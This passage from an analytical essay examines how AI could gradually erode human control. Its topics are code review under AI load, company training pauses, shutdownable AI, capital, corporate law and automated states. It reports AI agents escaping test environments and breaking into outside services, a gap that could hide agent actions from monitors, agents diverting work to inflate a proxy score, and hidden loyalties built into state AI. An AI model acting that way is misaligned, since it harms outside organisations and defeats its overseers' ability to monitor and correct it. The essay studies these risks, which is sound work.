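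Staff at AI companies describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also quote an Anthropic employee who realises, on days when everything breaks, that they no longer know what they have been doing. These remarks come from a few people, but they work at the companies where delegation has gone furthest.

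Other studies disagree about how closely people read AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person and an AI tool together closed without any explicit review. Reviewers approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little responsibility for the code than when they came from core members, while the opposite was true of human-only changes. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both results could be true if many changes get no review and the rest get a slightly longer one.

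Using AI may also weaken people's grasp of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of them and felt less ownership of them. An executive who signs a strategy paper drafted by AI might likewise struggle to defend it or to say where it went wrong.

### Enough time to look

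*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized business software firm whose reviewers ran short of time. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests. The study uses the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the firm labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

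The firm reached its target in the tenth month. Because the number of developers had grown too, the total volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. This fits the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention to give.

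Reviewers who approve code without comment may still have read it carefully, so these figures do not measure *E* directly. They also come from a single company, whose developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. But the pattern matches what Aghion and Tirole predict for a principal with too many subordinates. Reviewers kept the right to reject code, but for a growing share of it they did not spend the time to find out whether they should.

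Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change than to submit a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. In the model's terms, α may be high. If so, the company loses little by checking less, as the furniture owner did at first, and the records would look much the same until α fell.

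It is unclear how far the load can grow. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "span of control", the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They argue that organisations need to know how many AI agents an expert can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes, and they expect the number to depend on the task. A person might safely oversee a hundred agents that sort invoices but only two that change the accounting rules.

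### Something else to do instead

A refusal is useful only if somebody can do the work another way, which becomes harder if people who use AI do not learn the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments on developers learning a new programming library with or without AI assistance. Bodkin and colleagues report that the developers who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading code and finding faults in it, and were not significantly faster on average. Reviewers need these skills to judge an AI system's code, and companies need them to carry on without the system.

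The experiments involved people learning something new, so they do not show that an experienced engineer forgets how to program after a year of delegating. That would be a different and probably slower process. In another controlled experiment, which He and colleagues cite, developers had no more trouble maintaining code that others had written with AI than code written without it. The greater danger may be that firms will stop training new experts, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

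The AI system may supply the options that the person with the final say chooses from. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI advice, and argues that a system can gain real authority by selecting the options a manager sees and framing the trade-offs between them. The manager can reject every option she is shown, but she may never learn of the others.

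The company that sells the model makes part of this choice, because its training sets limits that customers cannot change by rewording their instructions. Park tested this on 20 business scenarios, each with two defensible options, by adding circumstances that gave the model a legitimate reason to change its recommendation. One of Meta's Llama models was much less able to change its recommendation after the training that gives it its values than before. Leading commercial models were about as rigid as the trained Llama model, or more so.

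Park also calculates how far a model must move from its default behaviour to reverse a recommendation. By that measure, reversing a recommendation the model gives 99.9 per cent of the time takes more than five times as large a shift as reversing one it gives 90 per cent of the time. Some of this rigidity is useful, since a model should not recommend fraud because a company is having a bad quarter. The owner can also get round it as long as at least one alternative remains practical, such as asking a person, using a second vendor's model or running a model she has trained herself.

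### The price of refusing

He and colleagues studied a company that shows roughly what refusal might do to a firm that has come to rely on AI. Their main estimate is that AI use had multiplied pull requests per developer by about 1.46 by April 2026. If the company turned the tools off and everyone returned to their old pace, it would lose about a third of its code changes. That would hurt, but the company could survive it. A firm whose staff couldn't run its systems by hand might lose everything at once.

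An individual reviewer has different incentives. If she sends back an AI system's work, she delays a colleague and may miss a target. If she approves it and it fails, nobody in particular may be blamed. Approval is then the safer choice for her, even when the company would gain from a refusal. Experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, suggest that this can be changed. People who felt accountable for a decision checked more and relied less on the automated aid.

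Bodkin and colleagues propose to build on this with "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research that a team recently finished and, at short notice, questions the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. They must thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. If no one on the team can answer, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until someone can.

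This would make ignorance a reason for refusal and give people a strong reason not to approve work they hadn't read. Checking samples would also take much less effort than reading everything. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme that requires such understanding for development to continue, and they accept that competition could lead AI companies to weaken the audits over time.

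### The vetoes of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI traced the activity to a research model that it had begun training in May or June and did not intend to release. Its staff could have stopped the agents at any moment, but they did not know about the breach, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the breach ended.

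Other discoveries took longer. OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. In late September it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case they had found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere online. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

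In all these cases, OpenAI had the right to stop its agents but couldn't use it in time because nobody had the information they needed, so the company could only prevent the next incident.

OpenAI did use its veto after the Hugging Face breach, pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune reported in August that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, said at the end of August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

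OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised.

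The shelved release met all four conditions. OpenAI learned of the fault through testing before any customer had the model, and no outside event forced a quick decision. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it was able to wait. Once OpenAI knew what had happened, the training pauses also met the last three conditions. A two-week pause is a real setback in a race between a few companies, but OpenAI kept earning money from its existing products throughout.

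OpenAI has since resumed most of its work. It restarted training on 1 October, after having teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It also says they found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from its monitors, though they could have missed one.

An outside check was less reassuring. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on, but they had not verified this by late October.

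OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI said the new model outscored its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Shelving the earlier model therefore delayed OpenAI's new flagship by at most about seven weeks. The veto worked if the new model stays within its users' limits, but if the new model has the same fault, the veto only delayed the release of a model with that fault.

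OpenAI's leaders expect to use the veto again, and Condon quotes the company as saying that it will have to "hit pause" as AI develops and other problems emerge. OpenAI has also committed to slowing or stopping work on any system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The pauses so far are strong evidence that competition has not yet made those at the top of the AI industry powerless. But those pauses only delayed a new model while the old ones kept running, and nobody has yet had to switch off a system that a company or a country could not do without.

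### AI with an off switch

In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) asks what would happen if people could always switch AI systems off. The post summarises a draft paper, written with four of the gradual-disempowerment authors as mentors. It assumes that researchers know how to build powerful systems that shut down when asked and don't try to prevent it, and that these systems do roughly what their principals want. It then describes eight ways humanity could still permanently lose any real influence over the direction of civilisation.

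Three of them correspond closely to the conditions for a veto, and in each the off switch works but nobody uses it. Switching the systems off may do too much harm, because people have come to depend on them for food, power and medicine and no backup can do the same work. Organisations that ever stop their AI systems may lose out to those that never do. And people may be unable to coordinate a joint shutdown, since each would prefer that the others stop first.

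People might also remove the switch themselves. A ruler may come to trust an AI system more than any human successor. A board member may fear that a colleague or a hacker will shut down the company's systems at the wrong moment. A legislature that believes AI systems can suffer may grant them a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. These people give up their control for reasons that seem good to them, without market pressure.

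GideonF offers little evidence of how likely these eight scenarios are, and they differ in what they would mean for elites. In one, a few people who hold the switches gain power over everyone else, which is power concentration. In another, researchers fail to make some later system safe to switch off and it seizes power, so the starting assumption no longer holds. The argument that elites would also lose power rests mainly on the losses a shutdown would cause, on competition and on voluntary handovers. The pauses of 2026 count somewhat against the argument from competition, because OpenAI paused twice in three months and still released a stronger model in November.

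The researcher David Manheim objected in the comments that GideonF never makes clear what control people have now. Even if most citizens of a democracy want a company to turn off a data centre, they cannot reliably force it to. Manheim argued that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, and that AI has had little to do with this so far. David Krueger, one of the post's mentors, replied that AI had begun to matter in the last few years, and that older technologies for turning money into influence had mattered before that. He sees gradual disempowerment more as a continuation of this history, while his co-author David Duvenaud puts more weight on the change that would come once people are no longer needed.

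Manheim's objection is stronger for citizens than for elites. A voter who cannot close a data centre today has little of that kind of control to lose. Its owner can order her staff to shut it down this afternoon and expect them to do it, and she probably knows what would stop working. If, ten years later, the same order would also cut off her factories, her bank and the only systems she could use to check whether the order was right, she would have lost control that she has today.

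## Whether owning capital keeps owners in control

The owner of that data centre might lose the ability to shut it down and still receive the income from it. Many shareholders already collect dividends from companies whose work they could not describe, and most seem content. If owners kept receiving income when AI did nearly all the work, they might not mind losing control, since they could still buy what they wanted.

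### Why the income should go to people

Suppose the furniture company has $10 million a year left after paying for timber, machines and power. Today $7 million of that goes to staff and $3 million to the owner. If AI systems replace the staff and receive no wages, she gets all $10 million. Her profit would shrink once her rivals automated too and cut their prices, but the difference would go to people who buy furniture, not to the AI systems.

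Davidson makes the same argument about the whole economy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, and also considers what would happen if AI systems did earn wages. People can quickly build more computers to run more AI workers. If an AI worker costs $2 an hour to run, a system that charges $5 will lose its job to a copy that charges $2.10. Davidson thinks this competition could push AI wages down to running costs, leaving AI systems nothing to save. If some still earned more, he thinks governments could easily tax those earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

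Owners could invest well without outthinking AI, because a very capable AI system could invest for them, much as a venture capital fund does for its clients now. This would fail if the system sabotaged its client, but sabotage would require fairly serious misalignment.

Other critics of the gradual-disempowerment argument, writing on online forums, point to the stock market. Shareholders know little about their companies, and many chief executives do not understand most of what goes on in theirs. Shareholders still receive most of the surplus, and people keep buying shares because they are among the best investments available. A rich shareholder can pay to build an art museum without knowing how any of her companies works. These critics ask what would stop owners from being able to spend their companies' profits.

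Few people own much capital, so this argument fits Davidson's view that power concentration is more likely than everyone losing power.

### What happened to the landowners

Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital in their societies, mainly farmland. The factories, canals and railways of the new economy needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats seemed ideally placed to own them, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best. In *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) uses their decline to argue that people could enter the age of AI owning all the capital and still lose their economic power, even if everything stayed peaceful.

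One of Millidge's reasons is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave steady, modest returns. Factories were riskier, but they could earn far more and owners could build more of them, so industrialists who started with much less soon overtook the landlords. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital, perhaps including computing power and AI systems. People who own most of today's assets may be slow to give them up for assets they do not understand.

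Another reason is that landlords didn't know how much a factory would earn. They knew roughly what a farm plot would yield, so they could charge the farmer nearly everything it produced beyond what he needed to live. Suppose a landlord has three similar plots, and three manufacturers would pay up to 30, 40 and 60 for one. If he has to charge them all the same price, he does best at 30, which brings in 90. The plots are worth 130 to the manufacturers, so they keep the other 40 and can use it to expand. Millidge calls this "value leakage" and thinks AI agents could build up capital of their own in the same way.

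The history is not clear enough to support the argument. One commenter on Millidge's post objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families who kept their titles and estates, and that nobles once made up about 2 per cent of Europe's population, far more than live off inherited land now. Nobody in the discussion had figures on what became of a typical aristocratic family. Some aristocrats became industrialists, while others lost their land in revolutions and land reforms, which have little to do with missing a good investment.

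The aristocrats lost their position to other people. Another commenter argued that well-aligned AI would have changed the outcome even for them. If they had held a given share of the capital, the same share of all industrialists and workers would in effect have been wholly devoted to making them richer. On this view, the aristocrats failed because the people who understood factories were working for themselves.

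### Buying into the new economy

An aristocrat who spread his money across every new industry could have kept his share of total wealth. Modern investors try to do this with index funds, but those funds mostly track large, established companies. Millidge argues that in periods of rapid change, much of the growth comes from firms that did not exist a few years earlier. Even a professional investor cannot buy shares in every start-up in Silicon Valley. The most successful new firms may need little outside money because they can fund their expansion from profits, so their founders keep most of the shares.

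The law also restricts who can invest. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. These rules favour the founders, employees and wealthy investors who can get shares. They do not favour AI over people, since an AI system would have even more trouble qualifying as an investor. Restricted access is therefore good evidence for power concentration but weak evidence that people as a whole would lose their wealth.

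### How fast new wealth could overtake old

In a hypothetical economy, existing assets are worth 100 and grow by 5 per cent a year, while a new sector is worth 1 and grows by 40 per cent. The new sector catches up after about 16 years (ln 100 ÷ ln(1.40 ÷ 1.05)), when each is worth about 218. After 20 years, the old assets are worth 265 and the new sector 837. People who own only old assets are then more than two and a half times as rich as at the start, but they hold 24 per cent of the total.

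Whether people in general have lost anything depends on who owns the new sector.

| Who owns the new sector | Old owners' share after 20 years | Share held by all people after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Other people, such as founders | 24% | 100% |
| Old owners hold a tenth, other people the rest | 32% | 100% |
| AI systems that keep what they earn | 24% | 24% |

If founders own the new sector, power has moved from some people to others, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. The old elite has reason to complain, but people, rather than AI, still own the wealth.

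The old owners could also have protected themselves cheaply. A tenth of the new sector cost 0.1 at the start, a thousandth of their wealth. But they would have had to know what to buy and keep buying as new firms started up. If 15 points of the sector's 40 per cent yearly growth come from firms that start later, a stake in the original firms grows by only 25 per cent a year. The old owners' 10 per cent share would then shrink to about 1 per cent of the sector after 20 years.

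Millidge argues that losing even a little wealth to newcomers will eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing, because the losses compound. How fast this happens depends heavily on the size of the losses. Suppose the original owners start with everything and, each time the economy doubles, miss out on 1 per cent of their proportional share of the new wealth. They would still own half of everything after 138 doublings, which is far more growth than any economy could manage. If they missed out on 50 per cent, they would fall below half within three doublings. Millidge guesses that established owners capture less than half of new value today, so his worry is reasonable where growth is fast, although the wealth they miss out on today goes to human founders and employees.

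Wealth can pass to AI systems only if they can keep it. Millidge assumes they can, since he is describing independent AI agents with capital of their own. He sees little direct economic incentive to build such agents instead of ones that strictly serve their owners, and thinks independent agents are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that employers value people who can work towards long-term goals. However, a company can have an AI system manage a ten-year project without letting it keep the proceeds.

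Davidson's tax would matter a great deal if AI systems did keep their earnings, and how people used the revenue might matter as much as the rate. Suppose, in the example, that AI systems own the whole new sector, pay half their earnings in tax and reinvest the rest. If people spend the tax money on consumption, the AI-owned sector still grows by 20 per cent a year and overtakes the old assets after about 34 years, compared with 16 without the tax. If the government instead invests the money in the same sector on people's behalf, people own half of that sector within five years.

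Owners might also give their wealth away. In the most convincing version of his argument, Davidson imagines people gradually coming to accept AI systems spending some resources on their own projects, even worthless ones. More sensible investors would keep their money in the stock market, but they would start fewer AI companies because they disapproved of such companies, so their share of wealth would shrink. Legal ownership would not prevent this, since owners may do as they like with their property.

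### Owners who depend on the state

Shares are valuable only because courts and police will enforce ownership, and Davidson's tax can be collected only by a government that is able and willing to do so. People who come to live entirely on capital or tax-funded payments therefore depend more on the state for their security.

Critics reply that property already depends completely on the state. But AI increases how much an owner can lose. Suppose a woman earns $60,000 a year from her job and $20,000 from $500,000 in savings. If the government takes her savings, she loses a quarter of her income and can start saving again. If she has already lost her job to AI, she loses all her income and has no wages to save from.

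If AI shifts income from wages to capital, little changes for a billionaire's income, because nearly all of it already comes from capital. But the government has less reason to leave her alone. If it seizes a chip factory today, the engineers may leave and the machines may stop. If AI systems run the factory, the government can seize it and keep it running. The owner then loses a form of protection, much as citizens do when the state no longer needs their labour.

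Many people would also want the government to act. A commenter under Millidge's post pointed out that even if people owned all the capital, most of them would probably find its distribution grossly unfair and try to change the system. A state that can take half of what AI systems earn can do the same to shareholders. If it gives the money to citizens, elites lose and ordinary people gain, which the gradual-disempowerment argument does not predict.

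Another commenter thought that militaries and police forces would build very powerful AI partly to defend the existing system, including property. Owners would benefit as long as the government wanted to protect them and could control that AI.

### When an owner's AI works partly for itself

An AI system can cost its owner money without owning anything. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a system that spends part of its time on work nobody asked for. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives his own views.

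In the model, every firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for the owner's business and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, which earns it a "proxy score". At the furniture company, the agent might spend half its time finding good timber and half making its recorded savings look better. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it divides its capacity, or undo the division afterwards. The agent chooses the division that makes *J* as large as possible:

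*J* = *m*(*X*) × Π(*A* − *b*; *p*, *w*) + *f*(*b*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *J* | What the agent tries to maximise |
| *A* | The firm's total AI capacity |
| *b* | The capacity the agent diverts, from 0 to *A*, which leaves *A* − *b* for useful work |
| Π | The firm's profit before any common loss |
| *p*, *w* | The price of the firm's product and the wage it pays its workers |
| *f*(*b*) | The proxy score from the unauthorised task, which rises with *b* but ever more slowly |
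| *X* | Total diversion by the agents of all firms |
| *m*(*X*) | The share of profits that owners can expect to keep, given the risk of a common loss |

The common loss is an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output, such as a failure that spreads through systems many firms share. Its probability is *q*(*X*) = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*), where ξ measures how strongly diversion raises the risk. If the loss happens, people keep a fraction ρ of their income, so *m*(*X*) = 1 − *q*(*X*) + ρ*q*(*X*). The proxy score is *f*(*b*) = ψ ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀), where ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score and *b*₀ sets how quickly the gains from further diversion shrink.

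Market prices limit how much capacity AI agents divert from the business. If agents everywhere neglect their work, firms can profitably employ fewer people at the old wage, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable. Since the agent's objective includes profit as well as its score, it returns some capacity to the business.

The common loss has the opposite effect. As agents divert more in total, owners can expect to keep less of their profits, but the agent's score is worth as much to it as before. Useful work becomes less attractive by comparison, so agents divert more, which raises the risk further. Pinter notes that this feedback disappears if the loss reduces the score and the profits in the same proportion.

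When the feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In Pinter's example, agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity in the good state and about 87 per cent in the bad one. By the formula above, the risk of a common loss is about 14 per cent in the good state and 99 per cent in the bad one. There is a third equilibrium at 35 per cent, but small errors in what agents expect push the economy away from it. The example is severe, since a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output.

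A small change in the agents' priorities can also remove the good state. In the same example, ψ is 0.023, and if it rises to just above 0.027, less than a fifth higher, only the state with very high diversion remains. Below about 0.017, agents divert nothing, even though they still value the score. If misalignment increases slowly, owners might therefore lose little for a long time and then suddenly lose a great deal.

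People own every firm and receive all wages and dividends in both states, so ownership alone does not determine which state they end up in. Owners can make things worse by acting separately, because each decides how much AI capacity to buy without considering the effect on everyone else's wages and risk. In the one-sector version, Pinter finds that they generally buy too much and that a small joint cut would make people better off. With two industries, they can instead buy too little, because more AI in one can make useful work in the other more valuable.

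Owners can also pay for checks, such as hidden tests that make the score harder to fake. In Pinter's model, moving a little money from AI capacity to such checks reduces diversion and makes people better off.

Firms in the model still need human workers, while the gradual-disempowerment argument assumes that they can do without them. Pinter simulates partial automation by reducing the share of tasks that require labour from 65 to 55 per cent. Falling wages then restrain the agents less, but useful AI work pays better. Diversion falls from about 11 to 7 per cent of capacity if firms do not add more AI.

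To choose realistic values for his basic model, Pinter collected twelve answers from four language models about an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent, and that there is no second, worse state. These are AI systems' estimates about AI systems, not measurements, and the low diversion comes mostly from the models' answers rather than from the theory. Two of the 36 additional scenarios the models proposed had loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent.

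### What company law reserves for people

Owners also have legal rights that AI systems lack. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being, so an AI system cannot sit on the board. Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires only that at least one director be a natural person. According to its official notes, the others may be companies or firms. A later British statute includes a provision to extend the requirement to all directors.

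These rules require a person to hold the office but do not specify how much that person must decide. A Delaware board can have a single member, and it must manage the company or direct its management unless the company's founding document gives those powers to another "person or persons". A director can give written consent that takes effect upon a future event, up to 60 days away, and can withdraw it before then. The section on officers, such as the chief executive, leaves their duties to the bylaws or the board and does not repeat the natural-person rule.

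Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, staff reports or experts the company chose with reasonable care, since no director can check everything herself. The statute does not mention AI. A report that an executive presents to the board would probably count even if an AI system wrote it, though a court might disagree. A director who approves an AI system's plan after reading a summary may therefore face little legal risk, so the law gives her only a weak reason to look further.

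Shareholders have a stronger power, which is to remove directors. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. Someone who owns all of the furniture company can replace its board today. But if the company elects a third of its directors each year, shareholders can usually remove them only for cause, and replacing a majority at ordinary elections takes two annual meetings.

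A small shareholder has little reason to use her vote carefully. If a bad AI policy costs a company $10 million and she owns 0.01 per cent of it, she loses $1,000, so it makes no sense for her to spend $5,000 finding out what went wrong. She also gains little from a new board that depends on the same AI system for its information. The right to remove the board is therefore most useful to founders and other large owners, who lose enough from bad decisions to justify an investigation and have the votes to act on what they find.

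Under current law, an AI system has no property rights. It cannot hold shares in its own name or sue someone who takes its money. A company can do both, but it belongs to its shareholders. Even the A-corp that *How to Count AIs* proposes for AI agents would have a human owner.

An AI system that can't legally own property could still control wealth through a person who lends it a bank account and signs whatever it asks. The arrangement would be fragile, because the account would belong to that person, who could empty it at any time, and the system could not sue to get the money back. It would have to keep the person loyal in some other way, perhaps by making the arrangement worth more to them each year than the money in the account. A law that let AI systems own property would remove this difficulty, but at present only people can pass one.

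## Whether rulers stay in control of an automated state

Owners depend on police, courts and legislators to protect their property, and governments could automate that work too. A president would then give orders to AI systems instead of officials and soldiers. At first this would make her much more powerful.

### What a ruler gains

Soldiers may refuse a government's orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government also cannot treat its army and police, or the communities they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. Both limits weaken if machines replace soldiers and police. AI surveillance might also let a government find the organisers of a protest before it starts.

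Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi in an interview that anyone who wants to stage a coup or invade a country today needs many people to cooperate, which limits how abhorrent the plan can be. She expects this limit to disappear once a small group can run a vast AI workforce that serves the group's interests.

Rulers would also need less of their citizens' money. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated country to a "rentier state", which lives on income from oil or similar sources. Such governments face fewer demands from taxpayers and can pay the army and rich families to stay loyal. Suppose a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work and spending, so that a general strike could cost it most of its income. If automated firms later supplied 90 per cent, the same strike could cost it at most a tenth.

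David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks even democratic governments would use these new powers. In a podcast interview with Wiblin in August 2025, he imagined a country where 30 or 40 per cent of people have no job and plenty of time to protest. He thinks a state that let them all agitate as effectively as people can today would collapse, so any party in office would have to restrict them. This is a guess about how people without jobs would behave. A government with large revenues from automated firms might find it easier to pay them enough to keep most of them content than to restrict them.

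Rulers themselves would lose power only if something went wrong with the systems that replaced their staff.

### What a ruler would depend on instead

A ruler with an automated army still depends on that army and on the people who train its AI systems, install the updates and run the data centres. These people are far fewer than the soldiers they replace, and the ruler may have no way to tell what they have changed in the systems.

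Suppose a president has 1,000 human guards, each with a 5 per cent chance of joining a coup, and the plotters need 100 of them. If the guards decide independently, about 50 will join, and the chance of reaching 100 is less than one in a million. Now replace the guards with 1,000 machines running copies of one AI system, which has a 5 per cent chance of obeying the plotters. The average number of defectors is still 50, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 defect together. Real guards talk to one another and share grievances, so the human risk is higher than this calculation implies, but human plotters also have to find each other and keep their plan secret, which copies of one program don't need to do.

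The president could buy systems from several developers and have them monitor one another. She would then need someone who could tell which system was right when they disagreed.

A developer might also build in a secret loyalty, so that the system appears to serve the government but obeys someone else at critical moments. Auditors could test models for this. Hadshar points out that such audits would make it harder for an AI company to seize power, but might also remove a check on the government. A well-meaning company could have hidden a way to deactivate its systems in case a president used them against the constitution, and an audit might expose it. A president therefore has a strong reason to want these audits, while citizens might have mixed feelings about them.

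Elected leaders could also lose power to other elites. Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote, but she imagines political parties choosing their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer better state payments, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

### Whose orders the state's AI would follow

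Davidson wrote that he found it hard to see how the leaders of states could lose power unless AI was misaligned. Kulveit replied online by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If the US government's systems serve the government or the state in general, Kulveit argued, no human has any real power, and office-holders merely approve what the systems produce. If the systems serve one person, such as the president, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit thinks both the state and its citizens would fight.

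Kulveit and his co-authors assume that governments will build systems loyal to institutions. He also doubts that a few dozen people really control a state or a large corporation today. He thinks the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than he or she directs it.

An interior ministry, for example, might train its AI system on thousands of past decisions and reward it for drafts that ministers signed and courts upheld. The system learns to write what ministers and courts accept, so when a new minister wants something unusual, it gives her a well-argued memo explaining why her plan would fail. Her senior civil servants might write the same memo today, but they disagree among themselves, and she can promote the ones who share her views. If one system does the work of the whole ministry, she may have nobody else to ask.

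Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems such as ChatGPT. He thinks voters would benefit in the short run, because politicians who used AI would represent them better. Later, candidates would promise to keep humans in charge, but pressure from competitors would make whoever won break that promise.

Davidson replied to Kulveit by asking why office-holders would not see this coming and change the system's goals. Davidson also asked why the AI, if it is loyal to the state, would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

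An autocrat could act on Davidson's first question more easily than an elected leader. If he notices that a system is steering him, he can order his engineers to change it immediately, without anyone's consent. But he first has to learn of the problem, and people who work for autocrats have good reasons to hide bad news. He also has to be able to check that the engineers did what he asked.

An elected president who gave the same order would appear to be seizing power, and might in fact be doing so, because making the system follow her wishes instead of the ministry's rules would move the country towards Kulveit's personal dictatorship. She would also have little to gain from a repair that takes six years if she leaves office in four. A legislature could change the system's goals by law with less danger, but a majority would have to agree on what was wrong, and each party would suspect changes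 that seemed to favour the other. In a democracy, Davidson's objection therefore holds mainly for the legislature, and only while its members understand the systems well enough to write the law.

His second question is a better defence for democracies. A democratic constitution usually sets out how people choose their leaders and what each office may do. A system that faithfully pursued the constitution's purposes would bring a minister every decision the law assigned to her, and would obey her successor after an election.

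Good civil servants follow a minister's lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, without being her personal followers or running the country themselves. Kulveit's dilemma leaves out the possibility that AI systems could work the same way. A state could use separate systems for the executive, the legislature and the courts, and Hadshar is hopeful about giving several branches of government access to the best AI. But these systems could interpret the law differently. People would keep much of the real authority if they settled such disputes themselves, but if the systems settled them, ministers could still end up signing whatever the systems sent them.

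AI that pursues the state's official goals would not reliably protect an autocrat. If the goal is stability, the AI might treat an ill or erratic ruler as the main threat to it. If the goal is to preserve a party's leading role, the AI might help other party leaders remove him. He would therefore want systems loyal to him personally. His generals and relatives would object, because he would no longer need them, but unlike an elected leader, he would not have to overthrow a republic first. If he succeeded and the systems really were loyal, he would probably be more secure than any previous ruler.

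The ruler would still have to decide what happened after him. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggests that some people would knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over their domain and does as it pleases. Davidson objected that such people could instead hand over to AI that represented their interests. The bargain would then appeal only to a ruler who cared little about the distant future, or who needed power now and couldn't get well-aligned AI in time. The co-author thinks competition could put many people under that kind of time pressure.

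### Rulers who lost power to their servants

Duvenaud compares future owners to the landed aristocracy and future rulers to monarchs. He says kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but ended up as figureheads with very little freedom to act. Kulveit gives the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which he traces back to the customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. The office still bears his title, but he no longer has much say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

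A commenter objected that kings lost power through violence, not gradually and peacefully. Charles I of England went against Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. Britain's American colonies won their independence in a war, and the French executed Louis XVI. Only then, in this account, did Britain's kings give up their remaining powers peacefully. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of the others, which is closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

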